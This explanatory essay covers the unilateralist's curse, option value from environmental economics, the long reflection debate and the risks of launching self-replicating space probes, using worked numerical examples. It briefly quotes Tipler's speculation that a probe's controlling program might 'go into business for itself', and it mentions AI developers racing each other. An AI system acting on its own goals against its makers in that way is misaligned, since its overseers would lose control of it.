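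He thinks the curse matters most when there is a small chance of an extreme disaster, when regulation is weak, and when a technology is too new to have been regulated. Extreme disasters are so rare that people have little data and must rely on theoretical models, so their estimates differ widely and the most optimistic one is less accurate. He mentions research that makes flu viruses more dangerous, and says its defenders relied on safety reviews designed for ordinary science. He also says that a large technology company can reach huge numbers of people at once, so it should take special care with any product that might become too popular to regulate afterwards.

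This reply rules out most everyday uses of the argument but strengthens it for reserved decisions. A probe launch has no later stage at which a regulator could step in, and nobody has experience of one. The reassuring example of the city also depends on other countries being able to stop it. If a launch took an afternoon and the craft were soon out of reach, negotiations would have to take place before the launch.

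### When mistakes are shared, or values differ

The formula assumes that agents make independent mistakes. In practice they read the same reports, hire from the same universities and copy one another. If they all make exactly the same mistake, five agents are no more dangerous than one, and the risk for a V* of −1 falls from 58 percent to 16 percent. If half of the variation in their errors is shared, the risk is about 41 percent.

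Shared mistakes also weaken the remedies. In that half-shared case, a majority vote lets the harmful action through about 11 percent of the time, instead of 3 percent. The benefit of a vote therefore depends on the number of separate lines of evidence, which can be far smaller than the number of voters. One LessWrong commenter imagines a population in which 90 percent take their opinions from the same guru, who favours some action, while the other 10 percent follow many different teachers and all reject it. The 10 percent would look like a fringe, but their agreement could be better evidence than the majority's.

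Conformity in belief makes this worse. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) uses a network model to show that a tendency to conform affects a scientific community's beliefs in complicated ways, and in some of its case studies conformity did harm. If agents adopt the group's opinion before a vote, the vote collects fewer independent judgments. This favours the same LessWrong reader's advice to "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally," under which people argue for their own view as stubbornly as they like and then accept the result.

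A disagreement about values is a deeper problem for the model. Suppose two people agree on every fact about a probe launch, including how many minds will eventually live around other stars and how many of them will suffer, but one thinks this future would be wonderful and the other thinks it would be terrible. There is no V* that both are trying to estimate. If the first person launches the probe, she hasn't overestimated its value by her own standards. If she found out that everyone else had refused, she would learn only that they care about different things. She has made no error that a higher threshold or more discussion could correct.

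How far this objection applies depends partly on metaethics, the study of what moral claims are. If some futures are better than others regardless of what anyone thinks, then V* exists, people can be mistaken about values as they can about facts, and the model applies to both kinds of disagreement. If value depends on each person's attitudes, the model covers only the part of a dispute that concerns facts. One can estimate the size of that part by asking whether the nineteen companies that refused would change their minds after seeing the twentieth's data. If they would not, the case against a lone launch has to rest on something else, such as the affected people's claim to give or refuse consent.

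The original model also assumes that V* doesn't depend on who acts, and this assumption fails in a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that some developers of advanced AI hurry because each believes its rivals would be less safe, and calls the result a unilateralist's curse. A developer in this position is comparing acting itself with letting a rival act, and being humble about V* doesn't settle which is better. If it holds back alone, the rival might make the decision instead. A ban would address this problem if it stopped all of them.

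### Mavericks and whistleblowers

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge the most obvious objection to the principle of conformity, which is that the world might well be worse off if people had always followed it. Much of what we now regard as progress came from dissidents whom most of their contemporaries opposed. They admit in their 2013 working paper that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun, an implication they call embarrassing for their argument.

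They reply that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget the ones who did harm. If so, the historical record isn't evidence against the principle. People in the past may also have deferred too much, so that the curse pushed the overall amount of independent action closer to the right level. In that case, removing the curse helps only if the old deference has gone. Otherwise, there would be too little independent action. They suggest that deference may be weak today, at least in science, because scientists now win prizes for originality.

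They also consider whether past success was luck. A gambler can win with a foolish bet. A long run of wins would normally suggest skill, but the many bets people have placed on science may amount to one large bet that happened to pay off. This is the least convincing reply, because it could explain away any record of success.

In *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong writer argues that the old deference persists and always will. People still copy those around them, stay loyal to their group and punish dissenters, and better ways of doing things are hard to find. The writer thinks a general principle of conformity would add another obstacle to progress. A 2017 blog post, *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, raises a similar worry. If people conform more than they should when thinking alone, they may already conform by about the right amount when any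 one of them could act, in which case deliberately following the principle would make them conform too much.

These are good reasons not to apply the principle to everything, but they are much weaker against a rule that covers only irreversible, worldwide choices. The LessWrong writer's heroes include Ignaz Semmelweis, who had doctors wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom. Any hospital could have abandoned handwashing if it had failed, and the slaveholders who opposed Tubman were not weighing the common good. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm, is on the list for declining to start something irreversible. The writer accepts that caution is right in some areas, such as weapons technology, but prefers to argue from specific harms. That is reasonable when people understand the harms,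 but less reasonable for a technology that nobody has used.

Whistleblowers are a harder case. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents presumably thought a leak would do no good. If he had followed the result of an imagined vote among everyone able to leak them, he would have had to stay silent.

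Bostrom and colleagues reply that the result depends on who votes. The American public and opponents of the war elsewhere might have voted for the leak, and the group need not be limited to people who could act. But outsiders can't vote on a secret without learning it. The working paper suggests that insiders could instead imagine that the outsiders knew the secret, and ask whether a majority of them would then want it released. The insider would have to guess what millions of strangers would think, and most people assume that strangers agree with them.

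The working paper also warns that the principle could help groups that ought to fail. If mafia bosses each stay in a cartel out of respect for the others' judgment, the cartel survives. Similarly, when officials hide the same embarrassing secret, their agreement is weak evidence about the common good because they all have the same reason to want it kept.

Ellsberg's leak would also fail the test for a reserved decision. It could not be taken back, but it gave people a choice about the war that they had not known they had. A less clear case is that of the magazine *The Progressive*, which in 1979 published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, probably known to only four governments. Its staff argued that secrecy let a small security elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny, and that this outweighed the risk of helping other countries build the bomb. Part of that argument resembles Ellsberg's,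 but readers could debate nuclear policy without learning how the weapon works. An exception for whistleblowers could reasonably protect people who reveal that a dangerous project exists without protecting those who publish the instructions for it.

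## Estimating what waiting is worth

If only one company could launch a self-replicating probe, and its judgment was as good as anyone's, the unilateralist's curse would give no reason to stop it. The company might still do better to wait, because launching would remove the chance to decide later, when people may know more. Economists call the value of keeping that chance open "option value".

The idea that waiting has value comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, objected to studies of pollution damage that treated uncertain effects as certain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. He showed that planners who replace each uncertain future value with its average choose the irreversible option too often, even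 if they don't mind taking risks. Economists often call the value of waiting "quasi-option value", because "option value" was already the name of an older idea that depends on people's dislike of risk.

The OECD chapter *Quasi-option value* gives an example in which a government can clear a forest for farmland or keep it. The government knows what the crops will be worth, but not whether the forest holds valuable genetic information. Keeping the forest for good is worth 320 if it does and 60 if it doesn't. Keeping it for now and clearing it later is worth 140 either way. A government that waits until it knows will get 320 or 140, whereas one that promises today to keep the forest forever might get only 60.

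Waiting is therefore better than a permanent promise to preserve the forest. For reserved decisions too, option value can justify forbidding a launch until people know more, but it counts against a permanent ban, which also removes the choice.

### A worked example

Suppose launching the probe now would be worth +100 with probability 0.6 and −120 with probability 0.4, compared with never launching. The expected value is 60 − 48 = 12, so a company that had to decide today and cared only about the common good should launch.

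Now suppose the company can wait ten years and find out whether the launch would be good or bad. The delay cuts the value of a good launch from 100 to 90. If the launch would be good, the company launches and gains 90. If it would be bad, the company doesn't launch and loses nothing. The expected value of waiting is 0.6 × 90 = 54. Waiting gives up 6 of expected gain and avoids 48 of expected loss.

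If the company learns nothing in the ten years, it faces the same gamble with a smaller gain. The expected value is 54 − 48 = 6, and it should have launched at once.

Most real cases fall in between. Suppose that after ten years the company gets a signal, such as the verdict of a research programme, that is right with probability *a* whether the launch is good or bad. The company launches if the signal is favourable. It then gains 90 when the launch is good and the signal is right, which contributes 54*a*. It loses 120 when the launch is bad and the signal is wrong, which costs 48(1 − *a*). The expected value of waiting is therefore:

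54*a* − 48(1 − *a*) = 102*a* − 48

This exceeds 12 only if *a* is above about 59 percent. A signal that was right 55 percent of the time would improve the later decision, but not by enough to justify the delay.

| What the company does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Never launches | 0 |
| Launches now | 12 |
| Waits, learns nothing and launches | 6 |
| Waits for a signal that is right 59% of the time | 12 |
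| Waits for a signal that is right 80% of the time | 34 |
| Waits and learns the truth | 54 |

The numbers are invented, but changing them shows when waiting is worthwhile. If the wait were sure to reveal the truth, it would be worthwhile even if the value of a good launch fell from 100 to 21. If it would bring either a complete answer or none, it would be worthwhile as long as the chance of an answer was greater than one in eight. So waiting can be worthwhile even when the loss from delay is large or the chance of an answer is low, provided that people would recognise a real answer when they got one.

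The value of waiting also depends on how confident the company is. A company that is 95 percent sure the launch is good expects 89 from launching now and 85.5 from waiting to find out. Above about 92 percent confidence, launching now looks better than waiting. But because of the unilateralist's curse, the most confident company most needs to hear the option value argument.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general form, where E means expected value and both terms describe a decision that people have postponed:

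Option value = E[max(act, refrain)] − max(E[act], E[refrain])

In the first term people make the best choice in each possible future, and in the second they choose once, based on averages. The terms are 54 and 6 in the example, so the information is worth 48, or 42 after subtracting the 6 lost by waiting. The option value can't be negative, because someone who learns nothing useful can still make the choice they would have made anyway. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, used the averages.

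Fisher also states that postponing has value only because the decision maker learns by waiting and is still free to use what it learns. Waiting on a decision reserved for humanity therefore has value only if humanity learns something relevant and still controls the decision when it does.

### When waiting teaches something

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives as time passes, whatever anyone does. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning". Learning doesn't always work this way. For example, delaying a new drug without running a trial may teach doctors nothing about it.

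Engineers could learn much of what they don't know about self-replicating probes without launching one. They could test on Earth whether a cap on replication survives many generations of copies, and send a single probe that can't copy itself to report on its destination. Waiting is worth most when people can learn nearly as much from reversible trials like these as from the irreversible act. It is worth little when only the act can settle the question, such as how a civilisation spread over a thousand stars would behave after a million years.

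Few economists have measured option value, and their results differ. The OECD describes a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified keeping more forest. But uncertainty mattered considerably less than how much to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world and how fast its value rises as forests become scarcer. Corrigan and colleagues surveyed 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa. The compensation respondents implicitly wanted for going ahead at once, when they could have learned more by waiting a year, came to over 75 percent of the average amount they would pay for the improvement. That was a small survey about one lake, so it shows only that people can care a great deal about keeping a choice open.

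The Costa Rican result may matter more here. If disagreement over how to value a forest can outweigh the gain from better forecasts, the same could be true of a probe launch, whose value people disagree about far more. Ten years of research might settle whether the replication cap works but leave open whether filling the galaxy with minds would be good.

### The long reflection

The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have proposed waiting in order to answer that second kind of question. In their "long reflection," once humanity had made itself safe from extinction, it would spend a long time working out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible on a vast scale.

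*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects MacAskill's early statements of the idea. MacAskill starts from past moral errors. Aristotle was brilliant and cared deeply about ethics, yet he defended slavery. People today are probably making mistakes as serious as his, and feel just as sure of themselves. If humanity settled the stars now, it could spread those mistakes where nobody could correct them.

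Suggested lengths vary widely. *Long reflection*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, lists "centuries (or more)" from Ord, perhaps tens of thousands of years from the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research group, and perhaps a million years from MacAskill. MacAskill has also imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. He argues that anyone choosing a career would think for at least a few minutes, and that the equivalent for a civilisation that may last billions of years is tens of thousands of years.

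Nobody needs to fix the length of the wait in advance. Suppose the value of a good launch falls by 1 each year, as in the worked example. Waiting another year then loses 0.6 in expectation, while a decisive answer would avoid the expected loss of 48. At first, the extra year is worthwhile if the answer has more than a 1.25 percent chance of arriving during it. The proposed waits are so long because their supporters think a year's delay loses far less value on a cosmic scale than this example assumes.

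Ord explained in July 2026, in the discussion under *The Long (Self-)Correction*, that he and MacAskill want the reflection to delay only radical technologies and choices, such as superintelligence or the spread of humanity through the galaxy. People could adopt each of these after showing that its risk was low or unavoidable. He would ideally allow thousands of years for the reflection, and he has calculated that millions could pass before humanity lost an appreciable fraction of its future.

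MacAskill also suggests that people could pursue greater knowledge, empathy and cooperation before they settle which moral view is right, since almost every view favours these. If people never agreed, they might compromise by giving different parts of the universe to different ideals. He thinks it would be reckless to tell an obedient AI to work out what is right and then do it. He would rather have AI systems produce arguments and leave the judgment to people, at least at first.

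### Recent versions

MacAskill's more recent proposals are more modest. In a 2025 essay for Forethought, he listed ways to keep options open and warned that many of them might prove misguided or even harmful. They include preventing anyone from using advanced AI to set up or entrench an autocracy, delaying large-scale settlement and mining in space, making new global institutions explicitly temporary, and slowing the period in which AI speeds up its own development. These measures would give people more time without requiring them to agree on how to use it. Limits on space resources might take effect only after a trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1 percent of the size of Earth's.

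*For A Deep Reflection* (2026), a Substack essay, proposes a shorter wait with the same ambition. It accepts that nobody can freeze progress for a thousand years, but argues that AI may soon do more thinking in a few years than people could in a thousand. It also argues that the case for waiting doesn't depend on objective moral truth, just as someone who thinks beauty is subjective can still plan a better garden by thinking first.

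This faster version relies on superintelligence to help people reflect, but Ord wants people to reflect before they build a superintelligence, so under his plan it couldn't shorten the delay. Ord would use narrower and safer tools, such as Wikipedia and theorem-proving software. Those would probably leave the reflection much closer to human speed.

In *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), Wei Dai, a writer on AI and philosophy, questions whether time to think is what people lack. He argues that humans are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy, easy to manipulate, driven by status, and unaware of how incompetent they are, so humanity should spend the time correcting itself. Ord replied that he sees this as part of the same project. Both base their hopes on the moral progress people have made over thousands of years without anyone knowing quite how.

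In terms of the worked example, Dai doubts that humanity's signal would be right 59 percent of the time. A commenter on his post explains that people's conclusions depend on the order in which they meet ideas, so slightly different ways of reflecting could end in fierce disagreement. If ten equally careful reflections would reach ten different answers, the one humanity happened to carry out would be weak evidence of what is valuable. That is a reason to run several independent inquiries during the wait and see whether they agree before anyone acts on the results.

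### Can humanity become safe first?

In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker (2020) doubts that humanity could ever reach the long reflection. Stocker's example is nuclear war, the extinction risk that people understand best. Removing the danger completely might take a world government, or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Either would permanently change who rules everyone, which is the kind of choice the long reflection was meant to consider first. MacAskill allows that people might enhance their own intelligence before the reflection, but Stocker objects that whether to do so is another such choice.

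The value of waiting depends heavily on how long the wait is. Stocker reports Ord's estimates that the risk of extinction was about 1 percent in the twentieth century and is about one in six in the twenty-first. At 1 percent per century, humanity would have only a 37 percent chance of surviving a 10,000-year reflection. For a 90 percent chance, the risk would have to fall to about 0.1 percent per century. Only very powerful institutions could be expected to keep it that low for so long, but much weaker ones could be enough for a fifty-year wait.

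These risks count against waiting only to the extent that acting would lower them. One participant in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum discussion, points out that spreading to other star systems might do so, since most disasters are local. If so, delaying that spread could prolong the danger that people must remove for the reflection to work.

Ord's answer is that "first remove the traps, then reflect" is a simplification. People should deal with the immediate dangers before they reflect, and they can learn about slower dangers as they go. That seems right, and it suggests judging each safety measure by the same tests as a probe launch. A treaty that cuts warheads and allows members to leave closes off far fewer options than a world government does. It also removes less of the risk, so humanity would have to accept some danger to keep its political choices open. Stocker's objection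 is therefore strong against a perfectly safe pause of 10,000 years but weaker against postponing one act for a few decades.

Stocker suggests the best argument against his own case, which is that the reflection might be quick. By one estimate, all the humans who have ever lived performed about 10^36 mental operations in total, and a computer the size of a planet could perform 10^42 every second. But somebody would have to build the computer first, and humanity could go badly wrong in the meantime. The argument also depends on more computing producing better ethics. More computing may produce better results in pure mathematics, where people can check proofs, but they have no agreed way to check moral conclusions.

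He also doubts that there is an answer to find. Like the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he thinks some good ways of life exclude one another. For example, no society could fully combine the share in politics that Athens gave many of its citizens with the military service and discipline that Sparta demanded. If Berlin is right, people could debate for ten thousand years without finding a single best society. They could still learn which options were terrible on every view and whether a compromise was workable, which might be enough for a decision about a probe launch.

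### Would the waiting ever end?

In his 2021 post *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, the economist Robin Hanson objects first to what the pause would require. He argues that many small local choices move together, and within a few decades they add up to changes that nobody could reverse without enormous effort. Preventing all such change for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and Hanson thinks this coordination would deserve the name "world government".

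His second reason is that living under such a regime would change people. They would grow used to a static world of debate, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the regime required a strong consensus, any small group could keep it in place, perhaps forever.

Ord says Hanson is attacking a straw man, because neither Ord nor MacAskill proposed banning all change. A commenter in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* adds that the reflection could allow many changes that are very hard to reverse, as long as it ruled out those that cannot be reversed even in principle. A reply to the comment is that only extinction is irreversible if people are willing to make any sacrifice to undo a change. Hanson has the stronger argument, because ordinary life is full of changes that people would not in practice sacrifice enough to reverse.

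A rule for reserved decisions avoids the objection in a different way. It doesn't apply to gradual changes like the spread of cars or of a language, because they have no launch date and no single agent behind them. Hanson himself allows that people might slow change in a few limited areas, for limited times, to think about especially important actions, and that is most of what a reserved decision requires.

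His worry about an endless pause is harder to dismiss. Suppose that waiting reveals the truth, but there is an even chance that humanity gets stuck and never acts. In the worked example, waiting is still worth 27, more than the 12 from launching now. But if a permanent pause also brought permanent surveillance, a loss of 30, waiting would be worth only 12, the same as launching now. The value of a ban therefore depends partly on how it can be lifted, and a rule that lets any small group keep it in force could cancel the option value that justified it.

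Hanson also isn't confident that constraints chosen after a long reflection would improve the future he describes in *The Age of Em*. In that future, society consists of brain emulations, which are minds copied from human brains into computers. He prefers even an unconstrained version of it to an eternal reflection. Some of his critics attribute his position to a difference in values. If they are right, better arguments about the length of the pause won't resolve the disagreement.

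Larks (2022), in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, argues that people might reason worse in a static world. People who misunderstand the world do badly in war, trade and engineering, which encourages habits of careful reasoning that philosophers can use too. Without that pressure, ideas could spread because they are fun to believe or because they let people punish outsiders. Without growth, people could get richer only at one another's expense, and they would use moral arguments to fight for larger shares. Japan closed itself off for centuries and, as far as Larks knows, produced no great advance.

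Larks deliberately attacks a harsh version of the proposal, with little or no economic growth, and says its supporters may not intend it. He concludes that reflection should go on alongside both growth and the settlement of other galaxies. His evidence supports growth much better than settlement. People on Earth could keep trading, building and competing while a few acts stayed off limits, and they would learn from their mistakes in the same way. A mistake about trade shows up within years, but nobody on Earth would see the results of a mistake about another galaxy for millions of years.

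### Who would be in charge later?

Waiting leaves the decision to people in the future, who may be worse than the people alive now. Winston (2023), in *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, uses this point to object to one argument for preventing extinction. On that argument, people who are unsure whether humanity's future will be good should keep humanity going anyway, since later generations can always decide to stop. Winston replies that in the worst futures nobody will be able or willing to stop, because a world whose inhabitants could reflect carefully and act together wouldn't have become so terrible.

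Winston quotes several writers who reach similar conclusions. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz add that people good enough to refrain from settling space on moral grounds would probably settle it fairly well if they did, so the option matters less to them too. Lukas Gloor objects that leaving the hard moral questions to wise successors protects us only when we need protection least. He still thinks option value counts for something, because later generations may discover things nobody alive today has thought of.

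The size of the problem depends on what careless successors would do. If they ignored what humanity had learned and launched anyway, waiting in the worked example would be worth 6 instead of 54, and it would be better than launching now if the chance of careful successors was above one in eight. If they instead used the probes to spread a tyranny, a sure loss of 120, waiting would be better only if that chance was above 76 percent.

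People who trust themselves might see that calculation as a reason to launch first. They should be suspicious of it, since nearly every faction regards its rivals as the careless ones. The calculation also depends on an early launch keeping the tyrants out, but later settlers might arrive with better technology and take over.

A commenter on Winston's post complains that its title is too broad, since the objection concerns preventing extinction, not keeping options open in general. This is the best reply for reserved decisions. Preventing extinction preserves bad options along with good ones, whereas a ban on launching probes removes an option from careless and careful people alike while it lasts. Another passage that Winston quotes, from Anthony DiGiovanni, even supports a ban. If people settle space before they have reflected together, the distances between settlements could make it much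 harder for them to coordinate against suffering later.

The objection still changes what waiting should involve. Besides keeping choices open, the people who wait have to stop a small group from seizing control of the decision, which is presumably why MacAskill's list begins with autocracy. Someone whose chief concern is preventing suffering may reasonably value the wait less than MacAskill does. As one of Winston's commenters observes, the argument works best for a person who will make the later choice personally, and humanity may not share that person's values.

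### Why one company cannot keep the option open

So far the worked example has assumed that the probe stays on the ground if the company waits. But twenty companies are capable of launching, so a rival may launch first. Suppose each of the other nineteen has an independent 10 percent chance of launching during the ten years. The chance that none of them does is only 13.5 percent. If a rival's early launch is worth 12, the same as the company's own, waiting is worth about 18, and most of the option value is lost.

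Restraint may even look like a mistake to AI developers who distrust their rivals. If a company expects a rival's launch to be worth 5 or less, it does better by launching first. All twenty companies can reason this way, though each would prefer that everybody waited. Private prizes for the first to launch add to the incentive.

Stocker thinks this would destroy any long reflection. The more likely someone is to break it, the less anyone gains by keeping it, so people would expect it to fail and act accordingly. He concludes that only authoritarian institutions could hold it together. Forethought describes the same structure in the race to build advanced AI, where the United States may fear that if it slows down, China will speed up. But Forethought is more hopeful, because neither government wants explosively fast change and each would probably detect the other's acceleration. They therefore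 face the choice repeatedly, and can respond to cheating in one round by ending their restraint in the next. For example, each could promise to limit how many new power stations it builds each year and watch whether the other did the same.

Repetition helps less with a probe, because the other companies can punish the launcher but can't get the option back. A rule would have to rely on the years of visible preparation before the launch, when inspectors could still find the factory and stop the work.

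Some options are also easier to keep open than others. A participant in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* doubts that anyone could impose a thousand-year ban on treatments that stop ageing while philosophers considered them, because nearly everyone would want one. He finds it more plausible to delay technologies that are very expensive and offer their makers little private benefit. Star probes might fit that description today, but would fit it less well if launches became cheap or ownership of other star systems became valuable.

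A common rule would be worth having even if it didn't bind every company. If it reliably bound fifteen of the nineteen rivals, the chance that nobody launched would rise from 13.5 to 66 percent, and the value of waiting from about 18 to about 40. The four companies outside the rule would account for nearly all the remaining loss, so the others would gain a good deal by bringing them in.

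## Self-replicating space probes

The worked examples so far used invented numbers. Published estimates exist for self-replicating probes, because astronomers have studied them for decades in connection with the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in a galaxy old enough for many civilisations to have crossed it. Calculations of whether aliens could have filled the galaxy by now also show what probes launched by humans could do.

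### How a probe copies itself

*Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) describes a self-replicating probe as a collection of robots and craft of different types, rather than a single machine. Together they can explore a planetary system, gather materials and build another collection like themselves.

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, start from a 1980 design by the engineer Robert Freitas. Its replicator would weigh 500 tonnes and take 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it would gather fuel slowly. They treat 500 tonnes as an upper limit and assume 30 grams. Their model for such a small replicator is an acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and grows into a tree that makes more acorns. The replicator would land on an asteroid, spread out solar collectors, draw materials from the rock and build bigger machines.

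They then ask how fast a civilisation could build the equipment for a mass launch. Their scenario starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Some of the power is used to throw material off the planet, and factories turn about half of the planet's material into more solar collectors, which beam power back to the miners. Each batch takes five years. Because each batch of collectors provides more power for mining, the work speeds up. The machines finish taking Mercury apart after 31 years, and most of the mass leaves in the last four. The collectors then power launches towards every galaxy within reach.

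| Engine for slowing down | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Launch time, 30-gram replicators | Launch time, 500-tonne replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The six-hour estimate therefore depends on a replicator that nobody knows how to build. Armstrong and Sandberg are least confident in two other assumptions, about the efficiency of the rockets and the amount of dust between galaxies. If there were ten times as much dangerous dust, probes would struggle to get beyond the small group of galaxies that includes our own.

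A company that wants to send one probe to a nearby star needs far less energy. At 1 percent of light speed, the slow speed in the 2012 paper, a 500-tonne replicator carries a little more energy than the world now uses in a day. A 30-gram replicator carries about as much energy as the electricity three or four American homes use in a year. Both figures leave out losses and the fuel for slowing down. *Pulsars as natural launchers of interstellar probes* (2026) still calls energy the main obstacle to interstellar travel, but with replication the launcher has to supply energy only for the first trip. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) points out that later generations require nothing more from the builders.

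### Why nobody can call it back

A probe travelling at 80 percent of light speed reaches a star ten light years away in 12.5 years. A pursuer at 99 percent takes 10.1 years, so it has to leave within about 2.4 years of the probe's launch to get there first. If it leaves later, the probe will already have started building copies of itself.

A radio signal would easily overtake the probe, but it would stop the probe only if the builders had designed it to shut down on command and every copy inherited that design. *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes* recounts Tipler's worry that the controlling program would have to be so intelligent that it might "go into business for itself". Christopher Chyba suggested that the probes might evolve to prey on one another.

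Tipler estimated that replicating probes could search the whole galaxy in 4 million to 300 million years, depending on their speed. Carl Sagan and William Newman calculated that a single probe, replicating exponentially, could turn the galaxy's entire mass into copies within 2 million years. According to *Cosmological thinking* (2010), they argued that nobody would build such probes because any species intelligent enough to do so would see this danger.

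The unilateralist's curse is a reason to doubt this, because one member of a species can launch probes without the rest agreeing. Armstrong and Sandberg list groups that would probably launch if they could, including space enthusiasts, some religious groups, and utilitarians who want to spread value across the universe. As a civilisation's energy supply grows, each group gets closer to being able to launch alone. If 100 such groups each had an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly deciding to launch, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one did.

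### What one launch could cost everyone else

The most immediate worry is that whoever launches first keeps nearly everything. Forethought argues that even within the solar system, a country or company could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent material superiority, because the Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* doubts that one power could dominate space forever, because sending power and data between planets is difficult and radiation does constant damage. That doubt is weaker for other star systems, because a colony can hold one permanently even if the people who sent it lose all control over the colony.

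How much a first launch secures also depends on speed. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, a probe at 80 percent of light speed takes 125 million years to reach a galaxy 100 million light years away, and one at 99 percent takes 101 million. A rival could start almost 24 million years later and still arrive first. The first to launch would get the nearest stars, but faster probes would overtake it on the way to distant galaxies, so latecomers would have a reason to spend heavily on speed.

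A race to send the fastest probes could use enormous resources. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, stopping a 30-gram replicator with a fusion rocket takes a craft of about 14 tonnes if it travels at 80 percent of light speed, and more than a billion tonnes if it travels at 99 percent. The faster craft would save only about a fifth of the travel time. With antimatter, the same increase in speed raises the mass only about fifteenfold, so nobody yet knows how wasteful a race would be.

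Hanson's paper *Burning the Cosmic Commons* describes how a race to settle space could also change the settlers. Those who use up everything to move on quickly outrun those who save something for later, so over many generations the frontier fills with cultures that care only about spreading. Forethought thinks that in the worst case this could destroy much of the future's value, but is unsure how much energy anyone could really burn for speed.

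Armstrong and Sandberg reply that Hanson's model assumes short hops from star to star. If a civilisation aims a probe directly at every target, two or three generations of probes are enough, and cultures have little time to evolve. This removes much of the worry about waste but makes the choice of initial values more important. If the colonies never change much, whoever programs the first probes decides the values of everything they settle, perhaps permanently and before anyone has examined those values. The long reflection is meant to prevent this.

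If the colonies do change, one of them might do something terrible. Jordan Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* lists ten threats that might end a galaxy-wide civilisation. One is vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which a more stable form of empty space expands at the speed of light and destroys all the matter it meets. Another is a self-replicating probe built to kill. Nuclear war and asteroids are not on the list, because their effects stay on one planet.

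Stone's central point is that a single colony could cause such a disaster, so each new settlement adds risk. *What to do in a vulnerable universe* quotes Ord's point that 100 billion settled systems would go through 100 billion centuries of risk every century. If each system had a one-in-a-trillion chance per century of setting off vacuum decay, the galaxy would have about a 10 percent chance of being destroyed in any given century.

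Much of this is guesswork. Stone's best guesses are a 50 percent chance that vacuum decay is possible and a 75 percent chance that killer probes could end a galactic civilisation. Milan Ćirković, in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, objects to speculation about weapons that destroy galaxies. He calculates that pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take all the energy in more than 3,000 Suns, and that the attack would last tens of millions of years. This is a good objection to that weapon, but killer probes could leave the stars in place and use energy they found on the way.

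A colony could also create suffering on a vast scale. Forethought adds that if star systems are easier to defend than to attack, neighbours might be unable to stop the suffering even if they learned of it.

The dangers from distant colonies are a weaker reason than the others for letting humanity as a whole decide on launches, because a launch that everyone approved would spread settlements just as widely. They are a better reason for attaching conditions to every launch, such as the AI guard that Forethought would put on each probe.

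### The case for letting people go

Phil Torres had argued that space settlement would produce many posthuman species, each with its own culture, living in permanent fear of one another and often at war. Ćirković replied that aggression and territoriality come from natural selection, and that descendants who no longer evolve by natural selection would lose these traits. Competition on Hanson's frontier could reward aggressive expansion in any kind of mind, which is a reason to doubt Ćirković's reply.

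His second argument is better. Torres treats all settlement alike, but a message takes minutes or hours to cross the solar system and years or decades to reach nearby stars, delays comparable to those ancient empires lived with. He thinks some of Torres's consequences would follow only over distances that take millennia to cross. He also argues that Torres's reasoning would justify repressive control of people on Earth, and that life on a single planet is more fragile than life on many, which is why he fears that sceptics could delay settlement.

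Armstrong and Sandberg expect that some groups, whether criminal or oppressed, will want to escape a dominant power. A persecuted minority would have a much stronger claim to leave than a company.

Self-replicating probes are hard to define. A ship that carries several couples, a library and a factory counts as one, because its passengers could eventually build and crew more ships. A ban on all such craft would stop refugees from leaving as well as stopping a company from launching probes. Refugees need somewhere to live, but they don't need to send machines to every star beyond it. A fair rule could let them go if their settlement accepted limits on further launches.

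Holding them to those limits from Earth would be very difficult. Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that the surest way for a dominant power to stop escapes is to send "police probes" across most of the universe before anyone else gets there. Enforcing a ban on expansion this way would therefore require the power itself to expand.

### What a century of delay costs

Ord estimates that the expansion of the universe puts about one five-billionth of the reachable universe beyond our reach each year.

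Armstrong and Sandberg's figures give a similar answer. A probe at 99 percent of light speed can eventually reach galaxies that are now about 13 billion light years away, and each year of delay shortens that distance by a little less than one light year. Volume depends on the cube of distance, so the share of reachable volume lost each year is about three times the share of distance lost, or again roughly one part in five billion. That is a little less than one of their 4.13 billion galaxies a year.

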